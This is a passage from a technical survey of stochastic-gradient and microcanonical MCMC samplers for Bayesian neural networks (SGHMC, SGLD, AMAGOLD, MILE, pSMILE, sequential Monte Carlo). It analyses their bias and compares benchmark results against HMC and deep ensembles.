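The other way is to pick a new subset at every step, so that the errors partly cancel. What remains depends on the gap between the average gradient of the chosen subsets and the full gradient. Betancourt calls this bias irreducible. That is slightly too strong when each step uses a fresh batch, because smaller steps then bring more batches into the average. But the price is enormous. For $d$ independent means of the kind in the first example, keeping $D$ at 1 over a quarter turn takes

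$$\frac{\tau}{\varepsilon} = \frac{d\,\tau^2 V}{2} = \frac{\pi^2}{8}\,\frac{dN}{B} \text{ steps},$$

or about $1.2\,d$ passes over the data, whatever the batch size. For a million means, that is 1.2 million passes, compared with 26 for full-batch HMC at its best step size.

The bias vanishes if the trajectory uses every subset twice, once in order and once in reverse, but this takes all the data and so saves no computation. Betancourt concludes that subsampling can work only when the data are highly redundant relative to the model. He recommends computing full gradients in parallel instead, as Izmailov and colleagues later did. A network with more weights than training examples is far from meeting the redundancy condition.

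### Friction in SGHMC

Chen and colleagues drop the acceptance test and use friction to drain the surplus energy. Friction with coefficient $C$ reduces the momentum by $\varepsilon C m$ in each step, which lowers $m^2$ by about $2\varepsilon C m^2$. Under the correct distribution $m^2$ averages 1, so friction removes $2\varepsilon C$ while gradient noise adds $\varepsilon^2 V$. The two balance when

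$$C = \frac{\varepsilon V}{2}.$$

*Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) gives the intuition that friction makes errors from earlier steps decay geometrically, so they cannot pile up.

For a real network, nobody knows $V$ exactly, and it varies from place to place. SGHMC therefore uses more friction than the balance requires and adds noise of its own:

$$\begin{aligned}
w_{\text{new}} &= w + \varepsilon m \\
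m_{\text{new}} &= m - \varepsilon \nabla \tilde U(w_{\text{new}}) - \varepsilon C m + \sqrt{2\varepsilon(C - \hat B)}\;\xi
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\xi$ is a standard Gaussian draw and $\hat B$ is an estimate of $\varepsilon V/2$. In practice users often set $\hat B$ to zero. The total noise variance is then $2\varepsilon C + \varepsilon^2 V$, but the friction balances only the first part, so the chain samples the posterior at a temperature of about

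$$T = 1 + \frac{\varepsilon V}{2C}.$$

With $V = 4$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $C = 1$, the temperature is 1.2. Gradient noise thus flattens the posterior, the opposite of cooling, and the bias disappears only as the step size goes to zero. (For the case $V = C$, the supplement of Chen and colleagues prints $1 + \varepsilon$ where this formula gives $1 + \varepsilon/2$. Their pseudocode for ordinary HMC also has the sign of the acceptance exponent reversed.)

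### SGLD and its bias

SGLD, which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011, has no momentum. With step size $\delta$, its update is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \delta\,\nabla \tilde U(w) + \sqrt{2\delta}\;\xi.$$

Chen and colleagues show that it is the limit of SGHMC for very strong friction. On a Gaussian posterior with standard deviation $\sigma$, it settles on the variance

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1 + \delta V/2}{1 - \delta/2\sigma^2}.$$

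The denominator comes from the finite step and the numerator from gradient noise. In the first example, with batches of 80 and $\delta = 0.01\,\sigma^2$, the finite step alone would inflate the variance by 0.5%, but gradient noise makes the variance 3.6 times too large. Gradually shrinking the steps removes the bias in the long run, but Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* that mixing slows as the steps approach zero.

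If we want the noise to inflate the variance by at most 10%, $\delta$ can be at most $0.2/V$. SGLD then needs about five passes over the data for the effect of its starting point to fade, whatever the batch size. The same algorithm with full gradients and a similar error also needs about five. So in this example mini-batches don't reduce computation once the chain has reached the posterior, though they do earlier, when the chain is far away and the gradient is much larger than its noise.

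Mini-batches compare even less favorably with full gradients when the posterior is wide in some directions and narrow in others. If the model is correct, gradient noise is strongest in the narrow directions, where it limits the step size. Crossing the widest direction with a 10% error in the narrowest then takes at least about $5\kappa$ passes over the data, with or without momentum, where $\kappa$ is the condition number. Full-batch HMC without the acceptance test needs about $2.6\sqrt{\kappa}$. For $\kappa = 10{,}000$, that is 50,000 passes versus 260. A perfect noise estimate $\hat B$ would cut the mini-batch figure about tenfold, but that figure would still grow in proportion to $\kappa$. Betancourt objects to friction for the same reason, that it gives up the long coherent trajectories that make HMC efficient.

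These figures come from Gaussian examples, and a network's predictions may tolerate much larger errors in the narrow directions. But theory has been slow to show a benefit from subsampling. Pillai, Smith and Zaman (2024) recall in *No Free Lunch for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* that researchers wanted to show that subsampling was better than using all the data, but early error bounds showed only that it was not much worse.

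Momentum helps when the noise is mild. Chen and colleagues sampled a pair of variables with a correlation of 0.9, and SGHMC estimated their covariance more accurately than SGLD, with less correlated samples. In the narrow direction, the noise variance was a tenth of the gradient's variance, whereas in the example with batches of 80 it is 512 times as large. On MNIST, SGHMC reached a low test error faster than SGLD. On a set of film ratings, the two performed about equally well, and both beat ordinary training.

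Real gradient noise also differs between weights and across parameter space, so a single temperature does not describe the bias. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* measured the bias of SGLD and SGHMC on three ten-dimensional distributions with known answers. On the curved Rosenbrock distribution, equal noise in all directions gave a squared bias of 0.005 for SGLD and 0.004 for SGHMC. Unequal, correlated or position-dependent noise raised it to between 0.07 and 0.16. On a funnel-shaped distribution, however, noise of unequal size caused less bias than equal noise.

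### A sampler with steps of fixed size

Mensch and colleagues reduce the effect of gradient noise without using more data. Their sampler moves every weight by exactly $\sqrt{2\delta}$, up or down, and the mini-batch gradient only changes the odds:

$$P(\text{up}) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{2}}\;\frac{\partial \tilde U}{\partial w_i}.$$

The weights move on a lattice. The average move is $-\delta\,\partial \tilde U/\partial w_i$, as in SGLD. The squared move is always $2\delta$, however noisy the gradient is. In SGLD, gradient noise adds $\delta^2 V$ to the average squared move. Gradient noise can still create false correlations between the moves of different weights in the lattice sampler. Mensch and colleagues prove that this sampler's error bound is never larger than SGLD's.

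The formula gives a valid probability only if $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ times the gradient is between −1 and 1. The implementation clips values outside this range, which introduces bias. If clipping is to be rare, for example only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations, $\delta V/2$ must be below about 1/9, and SGLD's variance would then be only 11% too large. At larger step sizes the lattice sampler relies on clipping, which the theorem does not cover.

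The experiments suggest that clipping does limited harm. The first used a linear regression with 20 weights and 1,000 examples, where the exact posterior is known. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that posterior. The divergence is zero for identical distributions, but sampling error alone would produce about 0.055.

| Batch size | Step size | SGLD | Lattice sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
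| 8 | 0.001 | 19.889 | 6.060 |
| 8 | 0.0001 | 0.483 | 0.202 |
| 32 | 0.001 | 2.441 | 0.729 |
| 32 | 0.0001 | 0.087 | 0.064 |
| 1,000 (all) | 0.001 | 0.058 | 0.058 |

The lattice sampler was about as accurate as SGLD was with batches twice as large, but neither came close to the posterior when batches were small and steps were large. Mensch and colleagues write that the lattice sampler also consistently beat SGLD in a logistic regression on medical data, but their table shows that SGLD was more accurate at a step size of 0.1 for every batch size from 8 to 64.

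They also sampled the parameters of a small classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, using a frozen language model's outputs. With small batches, SGLD lost accuracy and log-likelihood, while the lattice sampler stayed stable. SGLD with clipped gradients also did better than plain SGLD. Much of the lattice sampler's benefit may therefore come from bounding the steps, whatever the method.

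### Corrections that restore exactness

Other methods keep an acceptance test and save resources in other ways. *Scaling Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks with Symmetric Splitting* (Cobb and Jalaian, 2020) turns Betancourt's symmetric ordering into a practical algorithm that divides the training set into $M$ subsets. Each leapfrog step goes through the subsets in order and then in reverse, updating the momentum from one subset at a time and moving the weights a little between updates. The whole step is reversible and preserves volume, so an acceptance test on all the data makes the posterior the exact stationary distribution.

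Splitting the data into subsets saves memory. When Cobb and Jalaian sampled a 38,390-weight classifier on 48,000 images of clothing, ordinary HMC nearly filled the memory of their graphics processor. With three subsets, the same processor could have handled 144,000 images. But adding up the gradient in chunks before each ordinary leapfrog step saves the same memory, and they included this method as a baseline.

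At the same step size, symmetric splitting accepted 89% of proposals, compared with 76% for ordinary HMC, but the algorithm as printed computes every subset's gradient twice per step. If ordinary HMC used the same computation to take steps half as long, it would accept about 94% of proposals, according to the Gaussian formula. Effective sample sizes were also nearly equal, at 6.37 and 6.26.

Their comparison with mini-batch samplers is more informative. They classified vehicles from 223 sound recordings, using seven random splits of the data.

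| Method | Accuracy | Log predictive density | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC with symmetric splitting | 84.4% ± 2.1 | −0.51 | 0.228 |
| SGHMC | 82.6% ± 3.1 | −0.59 | 0.252 |
| SGLD | 78.6% ± 3.3 | −0.69 | 0.307 |
| Ordinary training | 80.3% ± 3.1 | −0.72 | 0.297 |

HMC had the best average on every measure, and its wrong predictions were less confident. Its lead over SGHMC is smaller than the variation between splits, so it is at best weak evidence that HMC is better.

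Zhang, Cooper and De Sa (2020), in *AMAGOLD*, compute only the acceptance test on all the data. Their sampler takes $K$ steps with mini-batch gradients and friction, then accepts or rejects the result with probability

$$\min\big(1,\ \exp(U(w_{\text{old}}) - U(w_{\text{new}}) + \rho)\big).$$

The term $\rho$ sums each mini-batch gradient times the distance moved, so it estimates the change in potential energy along the trajectory. If the estimate equals the true change, the proposal is always accepted. Zhang and colleagues prove that the posterior is exactly stationary at any fixed step size, with no need to estimate the gradient noise.

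They also prove that the chain converges at no less than $\exp(-x/4 - \sqrt{x})$ times the rate of the same sampler with full gradients, where

$$x = \frac{\varepsilon K d V}{\beta}$$

and $\beta$ is the friction coefficient. For $x = 1$, the slowdown is at most a factor of 3.5. For $x = 100$, the bound allows a factor of about $10^{15}$. Zhang and colleagues describe the slowdown as a constant factor, but holding it constant as the network grows requires a step size proportional to $1/d$. That is the dimension problem Betancourt described, and it now appears as a slow chain instead of a biased one.

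Zhang and colleagues ran a small experiment on a two-layer network with 60,000 training examples. SGHMC had a test error of about 3.7% with moderate friction and 90% with very little, which is as bad as guessing among ten classes. AMAGOLD's error was between 3.63% and 3.65% at all four friction settings. With batches of 2,000 and an accept-reject test every ten steps, their default, AMAGOLD's test would roughly double the computation. They suggest running the accept-reject test on a mini-batch too when that is too much.

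*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with Energy Conserving Subsampling* (2017) alternates between updating the data subset and running HMC with an acceptance test on the current subset. Because the trajectory and its test use the same examples, subsampling noise does not build up along the trajectory.

*AdamMCMC* (2023) draws each proposal from a Gaussian centred on the next point given by Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales each step by running averages of the gradient and its square. The acceptance test compares the loss at the old and new weights and the probabilities of the forward and reverse moves. As written, the algorithm computes both the gradient and the test on the full training loss. The test is exact if the running averages stay fixed, but they depend on where the chain has been, so the usual proof for HMC does not carry over directly. Each proposal is a single step, which makes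 the method closer to a Langevin sampler than to HMC with long trajectories.

### How closely other methods match HMC on CIFAR-10

Most people use samplers without any correction, so it matters how much this worsens the predictions. Izmailov and colleagues compared several methods with their HMC average in two ways. Agreement is the share of test images on which both predict the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, averaged over the images. A total variation of 0.1 means that, on average, a tenth of the probability is on different classes. The first row compares one HMC chain with the other two.

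| Method | Agreement | Total variation | Agreement, corrupted images | Total variation, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC chain | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% | 0.194 |
| SGHMC | 92.0% | 0.109 | 79.0% | 0.203 |
| SGLD | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.0% | 0.214 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 0.245 |
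| One network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 0.334 |

Cyclical SGHMC disagreed with HMC on 7.3% of ordinary images, not much more than the 6% on which HMC chains disagreed with each other. The gap was wider on corrupted images. Izmailov and colleagues write that deep ensembles beat SGLD and SGHMC on total variation for CIFAR-10, but their table shows SGLD and SGHMC slightly ahead. Deep ensembles agreed with HMC slightly more often than those two samplers on corrupted images, and they were much closer to HMC than variational inference was. So deep ensembles, which have no Bayesian derivation, matched HMC nearly as well as standard mini-batch samplers did.

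The mini-batch samplers matched the confidence of HMC's predictions more closely than deep ensembles or variational inference did. Predictions from SGLD were slightly less confident than HMC's, and predictions from a version of cyclical SGHMC that also rescales the steps for each weight were slightly more confident.

Matching HMC more closely did not make a method more robust. On corrupted images, cyclical SGHMC was 76.4% accurate, better than HMC but worse than plain SGLD. This fits the explanation that the exact posterior leaves some weights as random as they are under the prior. If so, SGLD's robustness comes partly from sampling the posterior badly, so one cannot use that robustness to defend Bayesian averaging.

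### What remains of HMC

HMC combines momentum, nearly exact conservation of energy over long trajectories, and a test that removes the remaining error. SGHMC keeps only the momentum. With $v = \varepsilon m$, $\eta = \varepsilon^2$, $\alpha = \varepsilon C$ and $\hat B = 0$, its momentum update becomes

$$v_{\text{new}} = (1 - \alpha)\,v - \eta\,\nabla \tilde U(w_{\text{new}}) + \sqrt{2\alpha\eta}\;\xi.$$

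Without the last term, this is stochastic gradient descent with momentum and learning rate $\eta$, the ordinary way to train a network. In the MNIST experiment of Chen and colleagues, $\alpha$ was 0.01 and $\eta$ was $2 \times 10^{-6}$, so the added noise had a standard deviation of 0.0002 per step. SGHMC therefore works more like noisy training than like the algorithm of Duane and colleagues.

The name that HMC and SGHMC share matters when someone cites a result as evidence about the posterior. A poor prediction from full-batch HMC with good convergence diagnostics points to the prior or the likelihood. With SGHMC, the step size, batch size or friction may also be the cause, so one should at least rerun it with smaller steps before attributing the poor prediction to the model.

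## Benchmarks of samplers started from trained networks

A chain that starts from random weights first has to find weights that fit the data, and ordinary training does that far faster. Much recent work therefore leaves the search to training and brings in a sampler only afterwards:

1. Train several networks from different random weights, as for a deep ensemble.
2. Start a short chain from each trained network and discard its early samples.
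3. Average the predictions of all the remaining samples from all the chains.

Each chain starts from a separately trained network. The training runs find different modes, so the chains don't have to cross between them. The early samples are discarded because a trained network sits near the bottom of the loss, outside the typical set. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) ran such chains with NUTS. In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) replaced NUTS with a sampler that needs fewer gradient evaluations, and called the method MILE.

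### Motion at constant speed

The sampler in MILE is microcanonical Langevin Monte Carlo. It moves the weights at a constant speed of 1, and the gradient only changes their direction. With $d$ weights and a direction $u$ of length 1, the equations are

$$dw = u\,dt, \qquad du = (I - uu^{\top})\left(\frac{\nabla \log p(w \mid D)}{d-1}\,dt + \eta\,dB\right),$$

where $dB$ is random noise and $\eta$ sets its strength. The matrix $I - uu^{\top}$ removes the part of each push that points along $u$, so a push can turn the particle but never speed it up.

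HMC needs new momentum draws to change its total energy. Microcanonical dynamics stay at one fixed energy (hence the name, from physics) and still have the posterior as their stationary distribution. The gradient turns particles towards higher density, so the directions in a cloud of particles bunch together as the cloud climbs. The factor $1/(d-1)$ makes this bunching raise the cloud's density at exactly the rate at which the posterior density rises. The posterior is therefore stationary for any noise strength $\eta$, even zero, although some noise helps the particle reach new regions.

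For a standard Gaussian over a million weights, the typical set is a shell of radius 1,000, where the gradient also has length 1,000. After division by a million, the gradient turns the particle by about 0.001 radians per unit of distance, so the particle travels roughly the shell's radius before turning around.

### Why MILE has no acceptance step

Sommer and colleagues attribute a sampler's error to its starting point, its finite step size and its finite number of samples. An acceptance step removes the step-size error completely, but it requires smaller steps as the network grows. It may also reject nearly every proposal when chains start outside the typical set. They argue that slightly smaller steps without an acceptance step make the step-size error negligible compared with the other two.

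MILE instead adjusts the step size during warm-up until the variance of the energy error, divided by the number of weights, falls from 0.5 to 0.1. For a network of 500 weights, 0.1 means energy errors of about 7 per step. By the Gaussian formula, an acceptance step would then accept fewer than one proposal in a thousand. These errors may do little harm to the predictions, as was the case with large steps in the test by Izmailov and colleagues, but the samples no longer come from the exact posterior.

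MILE also changes the original tuning scheme, which starts with a step size of $\sqrt{d}$. That is far too large for a network, so MILE starts with the learning rate from training. On four small data sets, the unmodified sampler broke down numerically in 78% to 86% of chains, even when started from trained networks, while MILE had no such failures.

### MILE against NUTS and deep ensembles

Each MILE chain takes 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps, and keeps 1,000 or 100 of the samples. Each step needs two full-batch gradients, so a chain needs 120,000 gradients. NUTS nearly always reached its limit of 1,024 gradients per sample, or about 1.1 million gradients for 1,100 samples. On a bike-sharing data set of 17,379 rows, sampling took 5.4 minutes with MILE and 48.3 minutes with NUTS, after 5.7 minutes of training the starting networks. On the smallest data set, a yacht data set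 of 308 rows, MILE was slightly slower than NUTS.

The speed-up is largely the ratio of two budgets that the researchers chose. It is a real gain only if MILE's samples are as good as those from NUTS, and the evidence on that is mixed. MILE's effective sample size was similar to or higher than that of NUTS. But when Sommer and colleagues compared the four quarters of each chain, R-hat stayed well above 1.1, so the chains had not converged even locally.

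The table compares predictions on six regression problems. The networks have two hidden layers of 16 units, and each method uses 12 chains or ensemble members. Calibration error measures the gap between the actual and stated coverage of 50%, 75%, 90% and 95% intervals.

| Data | Log predictive density: ensemble | NUTS | MILE | Calibration error: ensemble | NUTS | MILE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
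| Airfoil | 0.024 | 0.558 | 0.612 | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| Bike sharing | 0.390 | 0.625 | 0.645 | 0.125 | 0.080 | 0.081 |
| Concrete | −0.072 | 0.301 | 0.336 | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| Energy | 1.227 | 2.072 | 2.300 | 0.215 | 0.032 | 0.061 |
| Protein | −1.024 | −0.760 | −0.750 | 0.054 | 0.056 | 0.057 |
| Yacht | 1.623 | 2.674 | 2.859 | 0.253 | 0.188 | 0.133 |

MILE had the best log predictive density on all six data sets but beat the deep ensemble on calibration error on only three. Much of its advantage came from more accurate predictions. For example, its root mean squared error on the energy data was 0.034, compared with 0.120 for the ensemble. The sampled models tended to be slightly underconfident, while the ensemble was overconfident on some data sets and underconfident on others.

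MILE can be badly overconfident on very small classification problems. Sommer and colleagues compared it with another sampling method on seven data sets, and MILE had the better log loss on five. But on 207 sonar recordings in two classes, its log loss was 0.979, worse than the 0.693 a model would get by always giving each class a probability of 50%. MILE classified 78% of the recordings correctly, so some of its wrong predictions must have been very confident.

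They also tested the symmetric-splitting HMC of Cobb and Jalaian on photographs of clothing, using a network with 61,706 weights. It reached 82% accuracy after 15 hours, while MILE reached 92.5% in 81 minutes. A single network trained in the ordinary way reached 89%, so the HMC chain had probably not reached the posterior. The largest network they sampled had 106,190 weights and classified film reviews using frozen word embeddings. On that task, MILE's log predictive density was −0.491, compared with −0.507 for the deep ensemble.

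### Mini-batch noise that only turns the particle

MILE needs full-batch gradients, which rules out large data sets. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* introduces its mini-batch successor, SMILE. In SGHMC, gradient noise adds energy that friction has to remove, whereas microcanonical dynamics keep the speed fixed, so noise can only change the direction. SMILE therefore adds no noise of its own and needs no friction. If the gradient noise is equally strong in all directions, the posterior remains the stationary distribution in the limit of small steps.

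Real gradient noise varies between weights, which biases the samples. If a flat posterior has two weights and the first has three times as much noise, most of the random pushes point along the first axis. These pushes can't deflect a particle already moving along that axis, so the particle is nine times as likely to head along the first axis as along the second. On a posterior that isn't flat, this directional preference upsets the balance between bunching and density.

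The effect was large in a test on a ten-dimensional Gaussian with very unequal widths. The squared bias was 0.003 with equal noise, 0.245 with unequal noise and 0.502 when the noise was also correlated. SGLD had a lower squared bias in the last two cases, at 0.184 and 0.189.

pSMILE reduced the bias to 0.038 and 0.055 by adding a preconditioner, which rescales each weight so that gradient noise is equally strong for all of them. The preconditioner estimates the noise strength from a moving average of recent gradients. Some bias remains because the rescaling ignores correlations between weights and omits a correction that the theory requires when the noise varies across parameter space.

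On three small regression problems, pSMILE came close to MILE when both made the same number of passes over the data. The log predictive density was 0.633 for pSMILE and 0.665 for MILE on airfoil, 0.221 and 0.226 on bike sharing, and 2.018 and 2.204 on energy. The difference on energy is several times the spread between runs, although the paper describes the gap as closed. Mini-batches did not reduce the number of passes needed in this comparison, as the Gaussian examples would suggest. When pSMILE took as many steps as MILE, and therefore made far fewer passes, it scored 0.185 on bike sharing but only 0.438 on airfoil.

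### A guardrail in place of acceptance

With fixed step sizes, SMILE and pSMILE both diverged on an image classifier of 428,000 weights, while SGHMC stayed stable. The developers added a guardrail that tracks the size of recent energy errors, fits a gamma distribution to them, and rejects any step whose error exceeds the 98th percentile. After a rejection, it restores the previous weights and sets the momentum to zero. Without the guardrail, accuracy on a larger classifier fell to 10%, no better than guessing.

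The guardrail prevents divergence but does not make the samples exact. It rejects about one step in fifty, however large the errors generally are, without checking whether the step led to a more probable region. A second rule increases the step size when errors are unusually small and reduces it when they are unusually large. This rule is set to reduce the step size about twice as often as it increases it, so steps tend to shrink over time.

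The developers tested the full method on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 (11.2 million weights), using eight chains or networks per method. They also tested it on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, with a vision transformer of 22 million weights and four chains or networks per method. Cyclical SGLD, a 2020 method, repeatedly raises the step size to explore and lowers it to sample.

| Method | CIFAR-10: log predictive density | Accuracy | Brier score | Imagenette: log predictive density | Accuracy | Brier score |
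|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | −0.303 | 90.0% | 0.155 | −0.986 | 76.9% | 0.337 |
| SGHMC | −0.291 | 91.0% | 0.139 | −0.784 | 75.8% | 0.344 |
| Cyclical SGLD | −0.258 | 91.4% | 0.126 | −0.782 | 76.4% | 0.333 |
| pSMILE | −0.260 | 91.4% | 0.126 | −0.771 | 77.3% | 0.311 |

On CIFAR-10, pSMILE and cyclical SGLD tied, so pSMILE's microcanonical dynamics brought no measurable benefit over the older method. On Imagenette, pSMILE was ahead, but only at its best step size, 0.15. Its log predictive density was −0.893 at a step size of 0.10 and −1.059 at 0.20, and the latter was worse than the deep ensemble's.

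The deep ensemble used less computation than the samplers. On ResNet-18, sampling took about 10% longer than training, so pSMILE used about 2.1 times the ensemble's computation in total, enough for an ensemble of 17 networks instead of eight. If the gain from averaging $M$ networks grows as $1 - 1/M$, which is exact for the Brier score and a rough guide here, those 17 networks would score about −0.292, closing only a quarter of the gap. Cyclical SGLD also had a small advantage, because its exploration phases were additional to the sampling budget.

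Calibration is harder to judge because *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* reports no ECE. It presents AURC as its check on calibration, but the values look like the area under the risk–coverage curve, the usual meaning of AURC. That area depends on whether wrong predictions get lower confidence than right ones, so a model can score well even if all its stated probabilities are too high. The Brier score doesn't isolate calibration either, because it also reflects accuracy.

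### Sampling or ensembling

When an ensemble of chains beats a single network, the gain can come from sampling or ensembling, whereas a gain over a deep ensemble can come only from sampling. Results for single chains help to separate the two effects. The table gives log predictive densities, with MILE as the sampler in the first three rows and pSMILE in the last.

| Task and number of weights | One network | One chain | Deep ensemble | Ensemble of chains |
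|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 7,452 | −0.725 | −0.684 | −0.486 | −0.430 |
| Clothing, 61,706 | −0.361 | −0.225 | −0.227 | −0.216 |
| Film reviews, 106,190 | −0.509 | −0.493 | −0.507 | −0.491 |
| CIFAR-10, 11.2 million | −0.439 | −0.355 | −0.303 | −0.260 |

On CIFAR-10, the total gain over one network is 0.180. Sampling contributes 0.085 (47%) if added before ensembling and 0.043 (24%) if added after, so ensembling contributes more in either order. For the small clothing network, sampling contributes less than a fifth of the gain. For the larger clothing network, either method alone gives almost the whole gain. On film reviews, the total gain is tiny, and nearly all of it comes from sampling.

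Sampling may help less than even these figures suggest. Each chain starts from a trained network and takes thousands more gradient steps, but neither paper reports a deep ensemble whose members received the same extra training. The CIFAR-10 baseline probably also had room to improve. Its single networks averaged 85.4% accuracy, while one pSMILE chain reached 88.6% and a Laplace approximation around one network, with its own training settings, reached 89.2%. The ensemble of eight pSMILE chains is also less accurate than the single ResNet-20 that Wenzel and colleagues trained with data augmentation, which reached 92.2%.

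### How far a short chain travels

Microcanonical dynamics have a fixed speed, so the step size and number of steps limit how far a chain can travel. On ResNet-18, SMILE took 15,000 steps with an initial step size of 0.015, which would give a path of length 225 at that step size. Even if the path were perfectly straight, the root-mean-square change across the 11.2 million weights would be only about 0.07, compared with a prior standard deviation of 1 for each weight.

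So the chain can't have explored directions in which the posterior is about as wide as the prior, and weights that the data don't constrain stay close to their trained values. This probably protects the predictions from the dead-pixel problem, but averaging over these short chains also leaves out most of the posterior's uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. Good scores on CIFAR-10 are therefore evidence for local averaging around trained networks, but only weak evidence of how the full posterior would perform.

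### Populations of weight settings

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) moves a population of weight settings, called particles, from the prior to the posterior in stages. The target at stage $j$ is proportional to $p(D \mid w)^{\lambda_j}\,p(w)$, with $\lambda$ rising from 0 to 1. Each stage gives every particle a weight of

$$p(D \mid w)^{\lambda_j - \lambda_{j-1}},$$

copies particles in proportion to these weights, and then moves the copies apart with a few HMC steps or similar. In principle this solves a problem that ensembles of chains have, because regions with little posterior probability lose their particles.

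Liang, Lukens and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo*, ran many small populations in parallel and weighted each by its estimate of $p(D)$. They proved that the average squared error falls in inverse proportion to the number of populations. However, each population has to run for a minimum time that extra processors can't reduce. This minimum was more than ten times the training time of one network, and accuracy collapsed for both SMC and parallel HMC when runs were shorter.

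Their remedy replaces the prior with a narrower Gaussian centred on a trained network's weights. The table shows results for a prior with a tenth of the original variance and a training set of about a thousand images of the digits 0 to 7. Disagreement is the mutual information between the label and the weights. The unfamiliar images include random noise and the digits 8 and 9.

| Method | Accuracy | Log predictive density | Disagreement, wrong predictions | Disagreement, unfamiliar images |
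|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained network | 92.3% | −0.253 | 0 | 0 |
| Deep ensemble of 10 | 92.4% | −0.246 | 0.055 | 0.122 |
| Short HMC, original prior | 78.4% | −1.273 | 0.325 | 0.598 |
| Short HMC, centred prior | 93.0% | −0.233 | 0.265 | 0.459 |
| Long HMC, original prior | 93.6% | −0.222 | 0.41 | 0.713 |

The long HMC run did best on every measure. On this small problem, its networks disagreed about six times as much as the deep ensemble's on unfamiliar images, which gives a much stronger warning that a prediction may be unreliable. A short run with the centred prior produced more than half as much disagreement as the long run. But the centred prior uses the training data twice, to place the prior and again in the likelihood, so the short run does not sample the original posterior. Liang and colleagues describe the running times as roughly equal to training one network, though their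 count for short HMC appears to leave out training the network on which the prior is centred.

With more data, small differences in average loss produce very large differences in particle weight. If two particles differ by 0.001 in average loss on 50,000 images, their log-likelihoods differ by 50, and one gets $e^{50}$ times the weight of the other. When Millard, Zhao and colleagues (2025) raised $\lambda$ gradually in *Humble your Overconfident Networks*, this imbalance reduced the effective sample size to 1. They instead divided the log-likelihood by the number of training examples, so that the whole data set counts as one observation. They call the result a cold posterior, although dividing the log-likelihood this way makes it extremely hot. They acknowledge that the sampler no longer targets the true posterior.

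Millard and colleagues' sampler, started from trained networks, had an ECE of 0.050 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.054 for a deep ensemble of five and 0.066 for one network. On CIFAR-100, its ECE was 0.100 and the ensemble's was 0.141. But the ensemble was more accurate on both datasets and had a lower log loss, at 0.254 against 0.309 on CIFAR-10. Millard and colleagues did not compare their method with temperature scaling, which might also have improved the ensemble's ECE.

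The sampler did much better under a change of data, when networks trained on CIFAR-10 classified photographs from STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes. The sampler's ECE was 0.075, compared with 0.208 for the ensemble, and its log loss was 0.914, compared with 1.444. The ensemble was still more accurate. This is some of the best calibration evidence for any method started from trained networks, but it is evidence for sampling from a heavily flattened distribution, not the Bayesian posterior. Millard and colleagues also had to stop the sampler by hand, because its validation loss could rise if it ran too long.

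Most iterations of sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) can use small batches. In *Investigating Batch Inference in a Sequential Monte Carlo Framework for Neural Networks*, using batches of 500 images for the first 90% of iterations and the full data set for the rest cut the running time about sevenfold compared with using the full data set throughout. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.0% to 97.8%. The paper doesn't measure calibration.

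### The case for sampling now

Sommer and Rügamer draw on much of this work in their position paper, subtitled *The Time for Sampling Is Now!* They argue that sampling now takes about as much compute as training, and that researchers should focus on exploring more of the posterior and making the samples easier to use.

The timings support a narrow version of the parity claim. Sampling takes about as long as training on bike-sharing data and on ResNet-18, so it roughly doubles the total time. For prediction, however, the ResNet-18 average uses 800 sampled networks, 100 times as many as the deep ensemble. Sommer and Rügamer report that some sampled models take up to 1,000 times as long to predict as one network, even when the work is spread over ten processor cores. They call this the main practical bottleneck and propose compressing the samples into a smaller set.

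On the airfoil data, one chain of 1,000 samples matched a deep ensemble of 35 networks and took less time to run. This is the paper's clearest evidence that sampling itself helps, because it rules out ensemble size as the explanation, at least for a network with three hidden layers of 16 units.

They also collect results from larger networks. On CIFAR-10, they compare pSMILE with the deep ensemble but omit cyclical SGLD, a sampler from 2020 that did equally well. The omission doesn't weaken their case for sampling, since both methods are samplers. For their largest image classifier, which has 73 million weights, sampling gave a calibration error of 0.005, compared with 0.014 for stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights from one training run. This comparison is direct evidence on calibration, but it doesn't include a deep ensemble.

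Sommer and Rügamer answer the objection that approximate methods will always scale at least as well by arguing that samplers can use those methods to find starting points. They also reject the objection that nobody can store many copies of a very large model, arguing that any organisation able to train one could also store the copies. They defend the usual Gaussian prior by pointing to good benchmark results, but those results would not reveal the dead-pixel problem.

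The strongest objection is that users can never be sure a chain has reached its stationary distribution. Sommer and Rügamer agree that nobody can guarantee this for a large network, and say they aim for a better approximation, not a perfect one. That goal is reasonable, but the theoretical argument for calibration no longer applies, because it requires samples from the actual posterior. Users therefore have to test a warm-started sampler on held-out and shifted data before trusting it, as they would a deep ensemble.

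## Experiments on language models, where only some weights are sampled

Researchers have also run warm-started samplers on language models, but they have sampled every weight only in tiny ones. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* reports a test on nanoGPT, a six-layer transformer with 10.8 million weights that predicts Shakespearean text one character at a time. The researchers trained four networks for 30 epochs and started a chain from each, using SGHMC, SMILE (which moves the weights at constant speed) or its preconditioned version, pSMILE.

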